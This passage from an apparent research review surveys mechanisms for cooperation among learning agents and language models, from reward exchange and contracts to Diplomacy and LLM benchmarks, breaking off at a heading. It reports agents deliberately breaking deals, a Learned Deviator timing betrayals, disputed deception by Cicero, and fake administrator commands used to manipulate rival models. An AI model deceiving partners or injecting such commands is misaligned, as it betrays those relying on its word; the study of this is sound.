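3. They take the largest $s$ at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total they observed.

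The agents start out selfish by design, because if they still become cooperative at some value of $s$, cooperation is probably the only stable outcome at that value.

| Game | Agents | Level with an equal split | Estimated self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 7 | 0.14 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Cleanup | 7 | 0.14 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | 0.20 | None: not a social dilemma |

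In Harvest, the group's average total rose abruptly from 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards to 540 when they kept 29%. At 29%, an agent receives about 12% of the reward for each apple that another agent picks, so it values its own apples about 2.5 times as much as another agent's. In Cleanup, an agent that keeps 25% values its own rewards twice as much as another agent's. Agents in both games could therefore stay noticeably selfish, but they had to give away at least two-thirds of what they earned.

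Reward exchange also produced a division of labour. In one group of selfish agents in Cleanup, three agents cleaned the river at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. After training with exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time. It picked no apples and was rewarded only through its share of the others' rewards.

Reward exchange did not improve welfare in Externality Mushrooms, even though the game's rules make it look like a social dilemma. Agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and others that reward the whole group. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so a selfish agent gains in the long run by eating those that reward the group, since others will later eat the new ones. In a further test, welfare was highest when one agent defected.

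These estimates depend on how well the agents learn, because "best" here means the highest total that trained agents reached. In Harvest, that total was lower than what one agent could earn with the whole orchard to itself. The estimates also depend on the agents' starting point. When $s$ was slightly above the estimate, agents that had only ever played alone also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The estimate is therefore closer to the level needed to get a selfish group to cooperate than to the level needed to train a cooperative group from scratch.

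### The smallest payment that works

An outsider who wants the agents to cooperate could pay them instead. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, asked how little this could cost. Their outsider can't change the rules, fine anyone or forbid any action, but the players trust it to pay what it promises. To make a chosen set of actions $\mathbf{z}$ dominant in a finite game, it must pay at least

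$$k(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_i \max_{a_i}\left[R_i(a_i, \mathbf{z}_{-i}) - R_i(\mathbf{z})\right],$$

which adds up what each player could gain by deviating alone. In the running example, each player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation costs 2. That is as much as it adds to the players' combined payoff. A transfer contract avoids this cost because it can charge a defector.

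If the chosen outcome is already an equilibrium, the formula gives zero. In the Stag Hunt game above, the outsider could promise slightly more than 7 to anyone who hunts alone. As long as both players believed the promise, each would do better by hunting whatever the other did, so both would hunt and the outsider would pay nothing.

### A principal that learns what to pay

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to games with many steps. At each step, the principal offers a contract, the agent sees it and acts, and the principal pays according to the outcome. Payments can't be negative.

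Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward that an agent in state $s$ expects from action $a$, leaving out the payment for that step. If the principal wants action $a^*$ and can observe actions, the smallest sufficient payment is

$$b = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^*).$$

The principal often sees only the result of the agent's action. In one of the paper's examples, effort costs the agent 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, while making no effort costs nothing and succeeds 10% of the time. A payment of 1 for success is just enough to induce effort, because the agent then expects $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$ with effort and 0.1 without it. The principal pays 0.9 on average for effort that costs 0.8, and the extra 0.1 is needed because it can't see what the agent did.

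The procedure alternately trains the agent to respond best to the principal's payments and the principal to choose the best payments given how the agent responds. With one agent and a game of $T$ steps, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most $T+1$ rounds if each side solves its problem exactly. The last step settles first, then the one before it, and so on.

With several agents, payments that make cooperation an equilibrium may leave mutual defection as an equilibrium too. Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for payments that make the recommended action best for each agent whatever the others do. Calculating these payments exactly is impractical in a large game, so they train the principal as if each agent either always follows the principal's recommendations or always ignores them.

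The experiment used the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player collect coins on a 7×7 grid. A coin is worth 1 to the player of the same colour and 0.2 to the other, so welfare is highest when each player collects only coins of its own colour. The principal was trained first, and then new, independent agents were trained under its payments. These agents achieved about the same welfare as fully cooperative ones, and the principal paid them just over 30% of that welfare. The agents followed the principal's recommendations in 80% to 90% of states. A simpler scheme that spent the same budget by giving the agents a constant share of welfare did much worse, because it paid too much in some states and too little in others.

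The paper compares this simpler scheme to the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, but those contracts paid for specific behaviour such as cleaning. The scheme is closer to reward exchange with outside funding, so the result shows the value of targeted payments more than any weakness of contracts between agents.

Slightly underestimating the smallest sufficient payment can also change the agent's choice. On a smaller 3×3 grid, about 30% of welfare again appeared to be enough during training, but the new agents fell short of full cooperation and found policies that earned them 5% to 10% more than the recommended ones. Raising the payments by a further 10% of welfare solved the problem.

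In these experiments, the principal is benevolent by design, valuing each unit of the agents' reward ten times as much as a unit of its own money, which comes from outside the game. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead funds the payments from within the group. Its version of Cleanup has five harvesters, and the principal chooses how many cleaners to recruit, up to five, and what share of the harvesters' rewards to give them. Testing a contract requires training a group of agents under it, so the search uses a statistical model to pick promising contracts and tests only 20 in each run.

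The best contract recruited all five cleaners and taxed the harvesters at 4%. Each harvester's return rose from 30.27 with no cleaners to 49.96, while each cleaner received 0.28. The tax was far lower than the 71% to 75% that agents gave away in the reward exchange experiments, due as much to the cleaners' poor outside option as to the contract's efficiency. The principal brought in the cleaners as extra workers, and they only had to expect a return of at least zero.

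### Agents that trade shares

In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) let the agents choose the shares themselves. Their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the running example with 3 subtracted from every payoff, so its self-interest level is also 2/3. They tried two ways of sharing.

In the first, each agent decided at every step whether to split the rewards equally, and they were split only if both agreed. The agents learned to defect without sharing. Agreeing to share in one step did not bind an agent in later steps, so it could defect and refuse to share in the same step.

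In the second, agents traded lasting shares in each other's rewards. Both agents had to consent to a trade and to its reversal, so an agent could not take its shares back just before defecting. When they traded in steps of 10%, the agents learned to cooperate and did well with each holding about 40% of its own reward and 60% of the other's. This was more sharing than necessary, since each could have kept up to two-thirds of its own reward. With steps of 50%, they also learned to cooperate, but slowly and after first drifting towards mutual defection.

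Kölle and colleagues then tested a small version of Cleanup with two agents. Before play began, each agent named the share of its own reward it wanted to keep, and the higher share applied to both. Either agent could therefore block sharing by choosing 100%. One agent learned to clean while the other picked apples, and their joint reward rose well above the level without sharing, although it was unclear whether the reward had stabilized. The layout helped because one agent started by the river and the other by the orchard. The researchers leave open whether agents can always find a stable set of shares.

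### Whether agents would agree to the exchange

A self-interest level describes how agents behave once an exchange is in force, but not whether they would agree to it. In the running example they should agree, because two cooperating players give each other equal amounts and end with 2 each, compared with 1 each without the exchange.

When agents' rewards differ, one of them may also need a fixed payment before it agrees to share. Suppose one player in the running example also receives a fixed income of 10, which counts towards the reward it shares. The self-interest level is still 2/3, because the income doesn't affect what either player gains by defecting. But if both players cooperate, keep two-thirds of their own rewards and give each other the rest, the richer one ends with about 8.7. It would get 11 with no deal, so it should refuse. The other player's reward would rise from 1 to about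 5.3, so it could offer a fixed payment in return for the richer player's consent and still gain. The self-interest level doesn't show that such a payment is needed.

Even when both players gain, they may disagree about how to divide the rewards. Willis and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player's rewards are about three times the other's. Mutual cooperation gives them 9 and 3 before any transfer, and one exchange of rewards that secures cooperation leaves each with 6. They suggest that a neutral "lawyer" could hold the part of the transfer that isn't needed as an incentive and divide it among those who cooperate. This could leave the players with 8 and 4, for example.

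A player's willingness to exchange rewards also depends on what it expects the other player to do. In the game of Chicken, each player wants to defect if the other will cooperate. With the payoffs that Willis and colleagues use, a player who expects the other to cooperate anyway can get 4 by defecting, but only 3 under an exchange that makes cooperation dominant. No such exchange will appeal to that player.

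In larger groups, reward exchange is also vulnerable to the free-riding that mediators face. If seven of the eight players in the public goods game keep just under 15% of their rewards and share the rest among themselves, all seven will still invest. The eighth player then gains 1.05 by staying out of the exchange, compared with only 0.2 by joining.

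## Agreements, broken deals and sanctions among Diplomacy agents

In most of the experiments so far, the environment carried out agreements or fined agents that broke them. In the board game Diplomacy, players can promise each other anything, but the rules don't make them keep their promises. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, used the game to study what happens when agents can break their deals, and whether other agents can deter them from doing so.

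### How Diplomacy works

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe before the First World War. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate and then all reveal their orders simultaneously.

All units are equally strong, so two units that try to enter the same province block each other. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example in which a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony both try to move into Paris, and neither gets in. If another red unit in Picardy supports the first, red takes Paris. The supporting unit can also belong to a different player. A player who relies on another player's support must order the attack before knowing whether that support will come.

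Kramár and colleagues added negotiation to existing agents for No-Press Diplomacy, a version of the game without communication. These agents had learned by imitating human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. One neural network suggests likely moves, and another estimates each player's chance of winning from a position. To choose its orders, an agent samples many candidates, simulates how the others might move, and picks the one with the highest average value. The researchers froze both networks when they added negotiation.

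### Contracts and negotiation protocols

A contract covers two agents and lasts for one turn. It is a pair of sets, $D = (R_i, R_j)$, each listing the actions one agent may take. An agent breaches the contract by taking an action outside its set. When contracts are binding, agents mask the excluded actions, much as the environment did in the Gifting game.

The researchers tried two negotiation protocols. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only available contract is peace. Each agent decides which of the other six to offer it to, and two agents are at peace if each offered it to the other. Neither may then move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold one of its supply centres, or help another unit do so. An agent can be at peace with several others at once. To decide whether to offer peace, it simulates the next turn with and without the contract and compares its average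 chance of winning.

Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies every order the two agents will give. Each agent can propose one contract to each of the others, and then chooses one contract from those it has proposed or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so a proposal that mostly benefits the proposer is likely to fail.

The agents look for contracts that both sides will want, using the Nash bargaining solution. If a deal gives two agents winning chances of $d_1$ and $d_2$, and they would have $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ without it, the best deal is the one that maximizes

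$$(d_1 - d_1^0)(d_2 - d_2^0),$$

provided that both agents gain. Suppose each has a 10% chance of winning without a deal. A contract that raises their chances to 16% and 11% scores $6 \times 1 = 6$, while one that raises both to 13% scores $3 \times 3 = 9$. The agents prefer the second contract, even though the first adds more in total.

The outside option is harder to estimate with seven players, because an agent that fails to agree with one partner may still reach a deal with another. The agents therefore simulate negotiations between every pair of players, repeatedly updating their estimates of what each could get elsewhere. They can examine only a small sample of contracts, since a player has between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ legal combinations of orders each turn.

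### What binding deals are worth

Kramár and colleagues mixed negotiating agents with silent ones that used the same networks, and played 10,000 games with each mixture. Negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents under Mutual Proposal and up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators available as partners.

Much of this advantage comes from the losses of the agents left out. Suppose the ratio of 2.49 applies to six negotiators and one silent agent, and exactly one player wins each game. The silent agent then wins about 6.3% of games and each negotiator about 15.6%, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. If all seven negotiated equally well, each would win 14.3%, because the contracts, as in Gifting, only change who wins.

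### Agents that accept deals and break them

The researchers next made contracts non-binding and introduced two kinds of agents that could break them. Both negotiate exactly like the honest agents. The Simple Deviator then moves as if it had signed no contracts. The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the deal, compares the best action the contract allows with its best action overall, and breaks the contract if it expects any gain from doing so.

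Even the Simple Deviator won significantly more often than the honest negotiators. This makes sense under a peace contract, because the deviator can still attack a partner that has agreed not to attack it. The Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators. A lone deviator that won three times as often as each of six honest agents would win a third of all games.

The honest negotiators were easy to exploit, however. The researchers had designed them for binding contracts, so they had no memory of past breaches. They would keep making deals with an agent that had cheated them every turn. A fairer test is whether deviators still do well against agents that respond to breaches.

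### Shunning and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. In both, an agent negotiates honestly until another agent breaks a contract with it, then changes its behaviour towards that agent for the rest of the game.

Binary Negotiators stop making deals with the deviator. Sanctioning Agents also try to make it lose. If $V_i$ is a Sanctioning Agent's own chance of winning and $V_j$ is the deviator's, it chooses actions to maximize

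$$V_i - \alpha V_j.$$

The weight $\alpha$ determines how much harming the deviator counts in the agent's objective. It is set to 1, so lowering the deviator's chance of winning by one percentage point counts as much as raising the agent's own by one.

Shunning greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it, but deviators could still win more often when there were few Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning worked better, and when Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. Neither defence reduces performance among honest agents, because it doesn't change how they play until somebody breaks a deal.

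Punishing a broken deal can lower the punisher's own chance of winning. Suppose one move would leave a Sanctioning Agent with a 20% chance of winning and the deviator with 15%, while another would leave them with 17% and 5%. An ordinary negotiator would pick the first. The Sanctioning Agent subtracts the deviator's chance from its own, which gives scores of 5 and 12, so it picks the second. It gives up 3 percentage points to take 10 from the deviator. The other five players together gain those 13 points without helping to punish the breach, so each player would prefer someone else to do the punishing.

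### Waiting until retaliation is weak

A deviator that breaks every slightly unfavourable deal soon makes several enemies. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a Learned Deviator that keeps all its contracts until a suitable moment, then behaves like the Conditional Deviator.

The Learned Deviator decides when to switch using two quantities. The first, $\phi$, is the immediate increase in its chance of winning if it breaks a contract. The second, $\psi$, measures how much it stands to lose from retaliation. $\psi$ is low if all the agent's contract partners are weak, or if its strongest partner has no other serious rivals and so already has good reason to attack it. The agent switches on the first turn when $\phi$ is above one threshold and $\psi$ is below another. The researchers tried a grid of thresholds, running more than 40,000 games for each pair, with one Learned Deviator against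 six Sanctioning Agents. The table shows the results for the best thresholds.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Its advantage in wins over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of the games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

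The best strategy was therefore to stay honest in most games and occasionally betray a partner near the end. The advantage was tiny: under Mutual Proposal, the deviator won about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. Chance could shift a ratio measured over 40,000 games by roughly 1.4% in either direction, so this gain is uncertain. The deviator won more than half the games in which it broke a contract, but it chose those moments carefully, so this doesn't show how much the breach itself contributed.

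People sometimes play Diplomacy in the same way, keeping promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the game's design may explain the resemblance, since betrayal benefits a player when the victim can no longer respond effectively. Sanctions that last only until the game ends weaken as the end approaches.

The 99.8% figure is impressive, but the deviator had only two numbers to adjust and faced six opponents that were certain to punish it. A more flexible agent might find better opportunities. It might also do better if some of the other agents also deviated, because the Sanctioning Agents would then have several targets.

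### Why the sanctions may not last

The Sanctioning Agents punish because the researchers programmed them to. A selfish agent that made the same threat would often not carry it out. In the example above, the selfish agent would choose the move that leaves it with a 20% chance.

Kramár and colleagues examined what might happen if the Sanctioning Agents could learn. They found only a near-equilibrium, whereas stable cooperation is possible in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents still have some incentive to break their own deals and, when punishing others hurts their own play, to stop doing it. If enough agents did either, cooperation could gradually erode. The researchers suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, a reputation system or a court might help.

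### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

Kramár and colleagues' agents could exchange only formal contracts, but Cicero, which Meta developed in the same period, negotiated with people in ordinary language. Bakhtin, Hu and colleagues (2022) describe it as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in Diplomacy. It combined a language model with a planning system, so its messages could support its planned moves. Cicero played 40 games in an online league and, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), dominated its human opponents.

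Meta's researchers tried to make Cicero truthful through what they called honesty conditioning. Live Science's *'Master of deception'* reports that Park and colleagues later examined Cicero's games and argued that it had learned to deceive anyway. The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* calls the deceptions "flagrant and many" and criticizes Meta's original article for not mentioning them.

Being truthful and keeping one's word are different standards. A player may sincerely promise not to attack another player, then receive a better offer and attack anyway. An agent that reconsiders its plans every turn can easily break promises this way without ever planning to deceive anyone.

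It is also hard to measure how often Cicero kept its promises, because messages in ordinary language may be vague or conditional. Meta's dataset contains 40,000 games and 13 million messages, but *Should I Trust You?* (2025) notes that it lacks thorough labels for deception. The paper proposes comparing the moves a player suggests to a partner with the moves Cicero predicts the partner will make. A large difference might indicate a trap, but it could also result from an honest but unusual plan.

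Cicero's victories also do not show whether honesty helps an agent win. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports on about two dozen games between people and Cicero, totalling over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed the people, but its strength was more in strategy than in communication, so it might have won whether or not it kept its promises.

### Do language models keep their promises?

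General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) tracked the promises of four models from 2025, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises in the negotiations. If it found several, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy checked the next orders to see whether the model had kept its promise.

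Average breach rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. They depended heavily on what the model had promised.

| Type of promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, such as not attacking | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| Neutrality | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Joint attack | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Support for another unit | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

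Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as an emerging grasp of strategy, with models keeping promises that require little of them and breaking those that limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas supporting an attack requires a correct order for the right unit at the right time. The judge counted a failure to act as a breach, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the orders that models gave in the main benchmark. According to the appendix to the preprint, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), models rarely used support moves and often got them wrong. When writing their orders, the models also saw only their own earlier summary of the negotiations, so they could have lost track of a promise.

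The models also broke promises at different rates partly because they made different kinds of promises. Nearly half of Kimi K2's promises concerned joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi K2 but broken each type as often as it actually did, it would have broken about 40% of them overall. The difference in mix therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap between the two models.

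The judges were only moderately reliable. Three versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how much randomness they used agreed 84% of the time on 50 messages, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Three copies of one model could also make the same mistakes, so a comparison with human judges would have been more convincing.

Some breaches were clearly deliberate. In one game, Kimi K2 threatened Italy, played by a weaker model, with war unless it withdrew its armies. Italy complied fully, but Kimi K2 later invaded anyway, after noting in its private diary that its army was well placed to threaten Italy. But when Kimi K2 played Turkey against Russia, played by OpenAI's stronger o3, it gave up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Russia moved against another Turkish city the next turn and eventually eliminated Turkey. The standard instructions to every model included "Expand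 aggressively", so these games are a poor guide to how the models would treat agreements elsewhere.

It is unclear whether breaking promises helped the models win. Kimi K2 broke the most promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest, yet their average scores in the main benchmark were 40.6 and 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. The main opponents were small models, and the study did not test whether they punished broken promises, which matters because an agent can profit from betrayal much more easily if its victims forget it.

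Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can also be manipulated in ways that formal contracts prevent. In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues instructed a model playing Turkey to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral Small. Lies succeeded in 11% of attempts, and messages containing a fake administrator's command succeeded in 31%. Kramár and colleagues' agents could send each other only contracts, so they could not have received such a command.

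Simpler games help separate dishonesty from incompetence, because a player has only one action to announce and carry out. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models in six one-shot games and found that they departed from their public announcements in about 56.6% of cases. When they did, the written reasoning of most models usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

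In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie* (2026), by contrast, most of the agents that broke their word had already written in their private plans that they would. How often each of the three models broke its commitments ranged from almost never to almost always, depending on the game. Broken promises were not always harmful. In one game, five Llama agents repeatedly announced the expensive option, then chose the cheap one, and earned 3 each, compared with 2 each at the game's Nash equilibrium.

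## Language models with enforced contracts

The Diplomacy models broke many of their promises, which the game did not enforce. Two studies from 2026 put language models in games whose code enforces agreements, and the models had to write the terms themselves.

### Four dilemmas and four mechanisms

For the CoopEval benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximize its own points. They also labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, to stop models from recognizing a famous game by its name. (Gemini recognized the Prisoner's Dilemma anyway.)

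The models played four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma**, with the payoffs of the running example.
- **Public goods**, the common-pot game, with three players, one unit each and a pot that grows by half.
- **Traveler's Dilemma**, where two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that price. Otherwise both earn the lower price, plus 2 for the seller who named it and minus 2 for the other. Two sellers who name 5 earn 5 each, but undercutting by 1 earns 6, and the same temptation recurs all the way down to 2.
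- **Trust**, where an investor decides whether to hand over 4 more units to a partner who already holds 1. The partner's business quadruples the money, and the partner either splits the result or keeps it. Investing and sharing gives 10 each, while neither gives 4 each.

The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners change every round and each model sees its partner's recent record. A richer version adds the records of the partner's earlier partners. The other two mechanisms, mediation and transfer contracts, require the models to agree on a design first. The contract procedure has four steps.

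1. Each model proposes a contract, which is a whole number for every action in the game. A player who takes an action with a positive number receives that many points from the others, and a negative number means paying them.
2. The models see all the proposals and approve as many as they like. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and chance breaks ties.
3. Each model decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if everyone signs.
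4. The models play, and the code makes the transfers.

A mediator proposal lists an action for each possible number of delegators, such as "defect for one, cooperate for two". After the vote, each model either delegates or acts for itself.

The models decide which behaviour to reward and by how much, but the researchers chose the format of one number per action, which is enough for games this small.

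### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. Take a game with a Nash equilibrium $\mathbf{s}^*$ and a set of actions $\mathbf{a}$ that every player prefers, so that

$$u_i(\mathbf{a}) > u_i(\mathbf{s}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

Under contracts or mediation, some subgame-perfect equilibrium then achieves the payoffs from $\mathbf{a}$. The same is true under repetition and the richer version of reputation if another round is likely enough.

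In the proof for contracts, every player proposes the same contract, and the players approve and sign only that one. Under it, anyone who plays their part of $\mathbf{a}$ receives a large payment from each of the others. If everyone plays their part, the payments cancel out. If a different contract wins or somebody refuses to sign, all the players fall back on $\mathbf{s}^*$. No player gains by deviating, because any deviation either leads to the worse outcome under $\mathbf{s}^*$ or makes the deviator pay the others a large amount.

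The theorem doesn't exclude bad equilibria, such as the one in which everyone rejects every contract and defects. Christoffersen and colleagues sought a stronger guarantee, with a theorem that every equilibrium maximizes welfare when there is a single proposer. Because the models in the repeated games were given only three rounds of history, those experiments are covered by a weaker version of the CoopEval result, which guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether language models find the good equilibrium.

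### How the mechanisms scored

The scores are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They are averages over every combination of the six models, with more than 50,000 decisions in total. The middle columns show the average payoffs for each game on the same scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
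|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, richer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts have the highest average score, but nearly all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. Contracts and mediation do equally well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition beats both in Trust. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a good mediator, which lowers scores more in a group of three because such a group is more likely to include one of them. If each player is equally likely to be any of the six models, a pair includes neither GPT-4o nor Qwen 44% of the time, compared with 30% for a group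 of three. Models signed the winning contract more reliably than they delegated to a mediator, and once the contract was in force, the right action was easy to work out.

The Trust scores are a poor measure of trustworthiness. If the investor hands over the money and the partner keeps everything, their payoffs of 0 and 20 average 10, the same as if the partner had shared. The average therefore depends only on how often investors invested.

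In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as profitable as not contributing, whatever the other players did. The figure for the Prisoner's Dilemma was 81%. In Trust, the success rate was 50% to 67% for every model except Claude, which reached 83%. One likely reason for the lower rates is that a partner who keeps the money gains 10 points, so the contract has to transfer at least 10, several times more than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Voting made up for bad drafting, since a group needs only one good proposal.

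Reputation did badly, and more information made it worse. Models were even less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that some mechanisms are easier for a model to understand. A contract states the new payoffs outright, whereas a record of past play needs interpreting. This is plausible, but in a side experiment contracts were the only mechanism that failed to fix Stag Hunt for GPT-4o and Qwen.

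Tewolde also warns that the ranking compares particular implementations. The models could vote on a contract or a mediator, but the reputation system gave them no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour.

### Who gained from the contracts

Individual scores under contracts varied widely. Gemini scored 1.138 without reasoning and 1.055 with it, compared with 0.831 for GPT-5.2, 0.778 for Qwen, 0.557 for Claude and 0.450 for GPT-4o. A score above 1 is more than a player gets when everyone cooperates, so it must come at other players' expense.

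Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Its low score comes almost entirely from the public goods game, where it averaged 0.846 points, less than the 1 it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Over the other three games its score was about 0.85, above the average for all models. The public goods figure has a margin of error of 0.624. The researchers ran each combination of models only three times, and a contract can set a transfer of any whole number, so a few agreements with large transfers could have had a large effect. The result is a reason for caution about large transfers, but weak evidence that Claude is generally easy to exploit.

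### Selection for higher payoffs

Users may switch to whichever model earns the most. To imitate this, the researchers used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which successful types become more common. Let $x_i$ be model $i$'s share of the population and $f_i(x)$ its average payoff against that population. At each step, the shares change according to

$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i\, e^{0.1 f_i(x)}}{\sum_j x_j\, e^{0.1 f_j(x)}}.$$

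Small advantages compound quickly. If one model consistently earns 0.1 more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by a factor of about 22,000 over the experiment's 1,000 steps.

Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that regularly cooperated, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With a mechanism, selection raised the average to 0.992 for repetition, 1.000 for mediation and 0.999 for contracts. Models that don't delegate, or that defect against partners who will retaliate, earn less and die out, so the remaining models meet mostly reliable partners. The effect was clearest for repetition in the public goods game, where the score rose from 0.33 to 0.99 because single defectors disrupted cooperation in fewer groups.

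Selection also removed the uneven gains. Gemini without reasoning fell from 1.138 to 0.999 under contracts because few models were left to pay it. In one public goods run, Qwen fell from the second-highest payoff to the second-lowest.

The researchers conclude that the mechanisms are robust against strong models, but the experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. Selection was limited to six existing models, none of them trained to exploit a contract or a mediator. A score near 1 shows that at least one of the six cooperates well with itself or with other survivors, but not that this population could resist a new model that is better at exploiting others.

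### Paying for each other's tiles

In CoopEval, a contract covers a single decision. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied longer agreements with a benchmark called CT-Bench. Two players, red and blue, cross a 4×4 board of coloured tiles from one corner to the opposite corner. Stepping on a tile uses up a chip of the same colour. The red player starts with 14 red chips, the blue player with 14 blue chips, and each has 2 green chips for the green start and finish tiles. A player who finishes gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and a player who doesn't finish gets 0. The shortest route takes six moves, so the players earn 140 points in total if they both finish in six.

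The 80 boards come in three types. On 20 of them, both players can finish alone. On another 20, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the red player can finish alone but the blue player needs help.

In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, but they can refuse when the time comes. A player that has already crossed the tiles it needed help with has no selfish reason to keep its promise. Before play begins, the players have up to eight turns to negotiate one of three kinds of contract.

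- **Coded trading contract:** lists the tiles each player will pay for. A language model turns the negotiation into a structured list, both players confirm it, and the code transfers the chips. A player who has run out of the promised chips scores 0.
- **Natural language trading contract:** covers the same kind of deal but stays in the form of the conversation. A language model acting as judge rereads it at every move and decides whether it applies.
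- **Points contract:** leaves the tiles alone and transfers up to 20 points from a player who finishes to the other.

In the terms used earlier, both trading contracts are action contracts and the points contract is a transfer contract. Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models, mostly by playing each model against a copy of itself. They instructed the models to be selfish and gave them the best route for each player. The table shows joint reward as a share of the maximum and includes a version of the game in which players swap chips immediately.

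| Contract | Promises to pay later | Immediate swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Coded trading | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Natural language trading | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Points | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Coded trading contracts raised scores by 0.12 when players could break their promises and by only 0.03 when they swapped chips immediately, as one would expect if the contracts mainly solve a commitment problem. Most of the gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which improved by 0.16 to 0.30, while the other three models changed by no more than 0.02. Llama Maverick had little room to improve, since it already scored 0.97 without a contract. Both Llama models tended to accept trades that did not benefit them, despite instructions to be selfish.

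Pairing different models gives clearer evidence. The table shows average scores on boards where each player needs the other. The first model listed in each pair moves first.

| Pair | No contract | Coded trading contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Qwen3-30B | 0.0, 8.0 | 54.0, 47.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, GPT-4.1 | 51.5, 3.2 | 65.2, 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1, Haiku 4.5 | 69.5, 60.5 | 60.0, 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 | 63.0, 70.5 | 60.8, 59.0 |

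When Qwen moved first without a contract, it kept only 6 of its 102 promises, so it often finished and left GPT-4.1 stranded. Coded contracts prevented this, and Qwen also scored higher with them. Haiku kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, and in that pairing the contract lowered the total score. An enforced contract is therefore most useful to an agent that doesn't know whether it can trust its partner.

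### Why natural language contracts did worse

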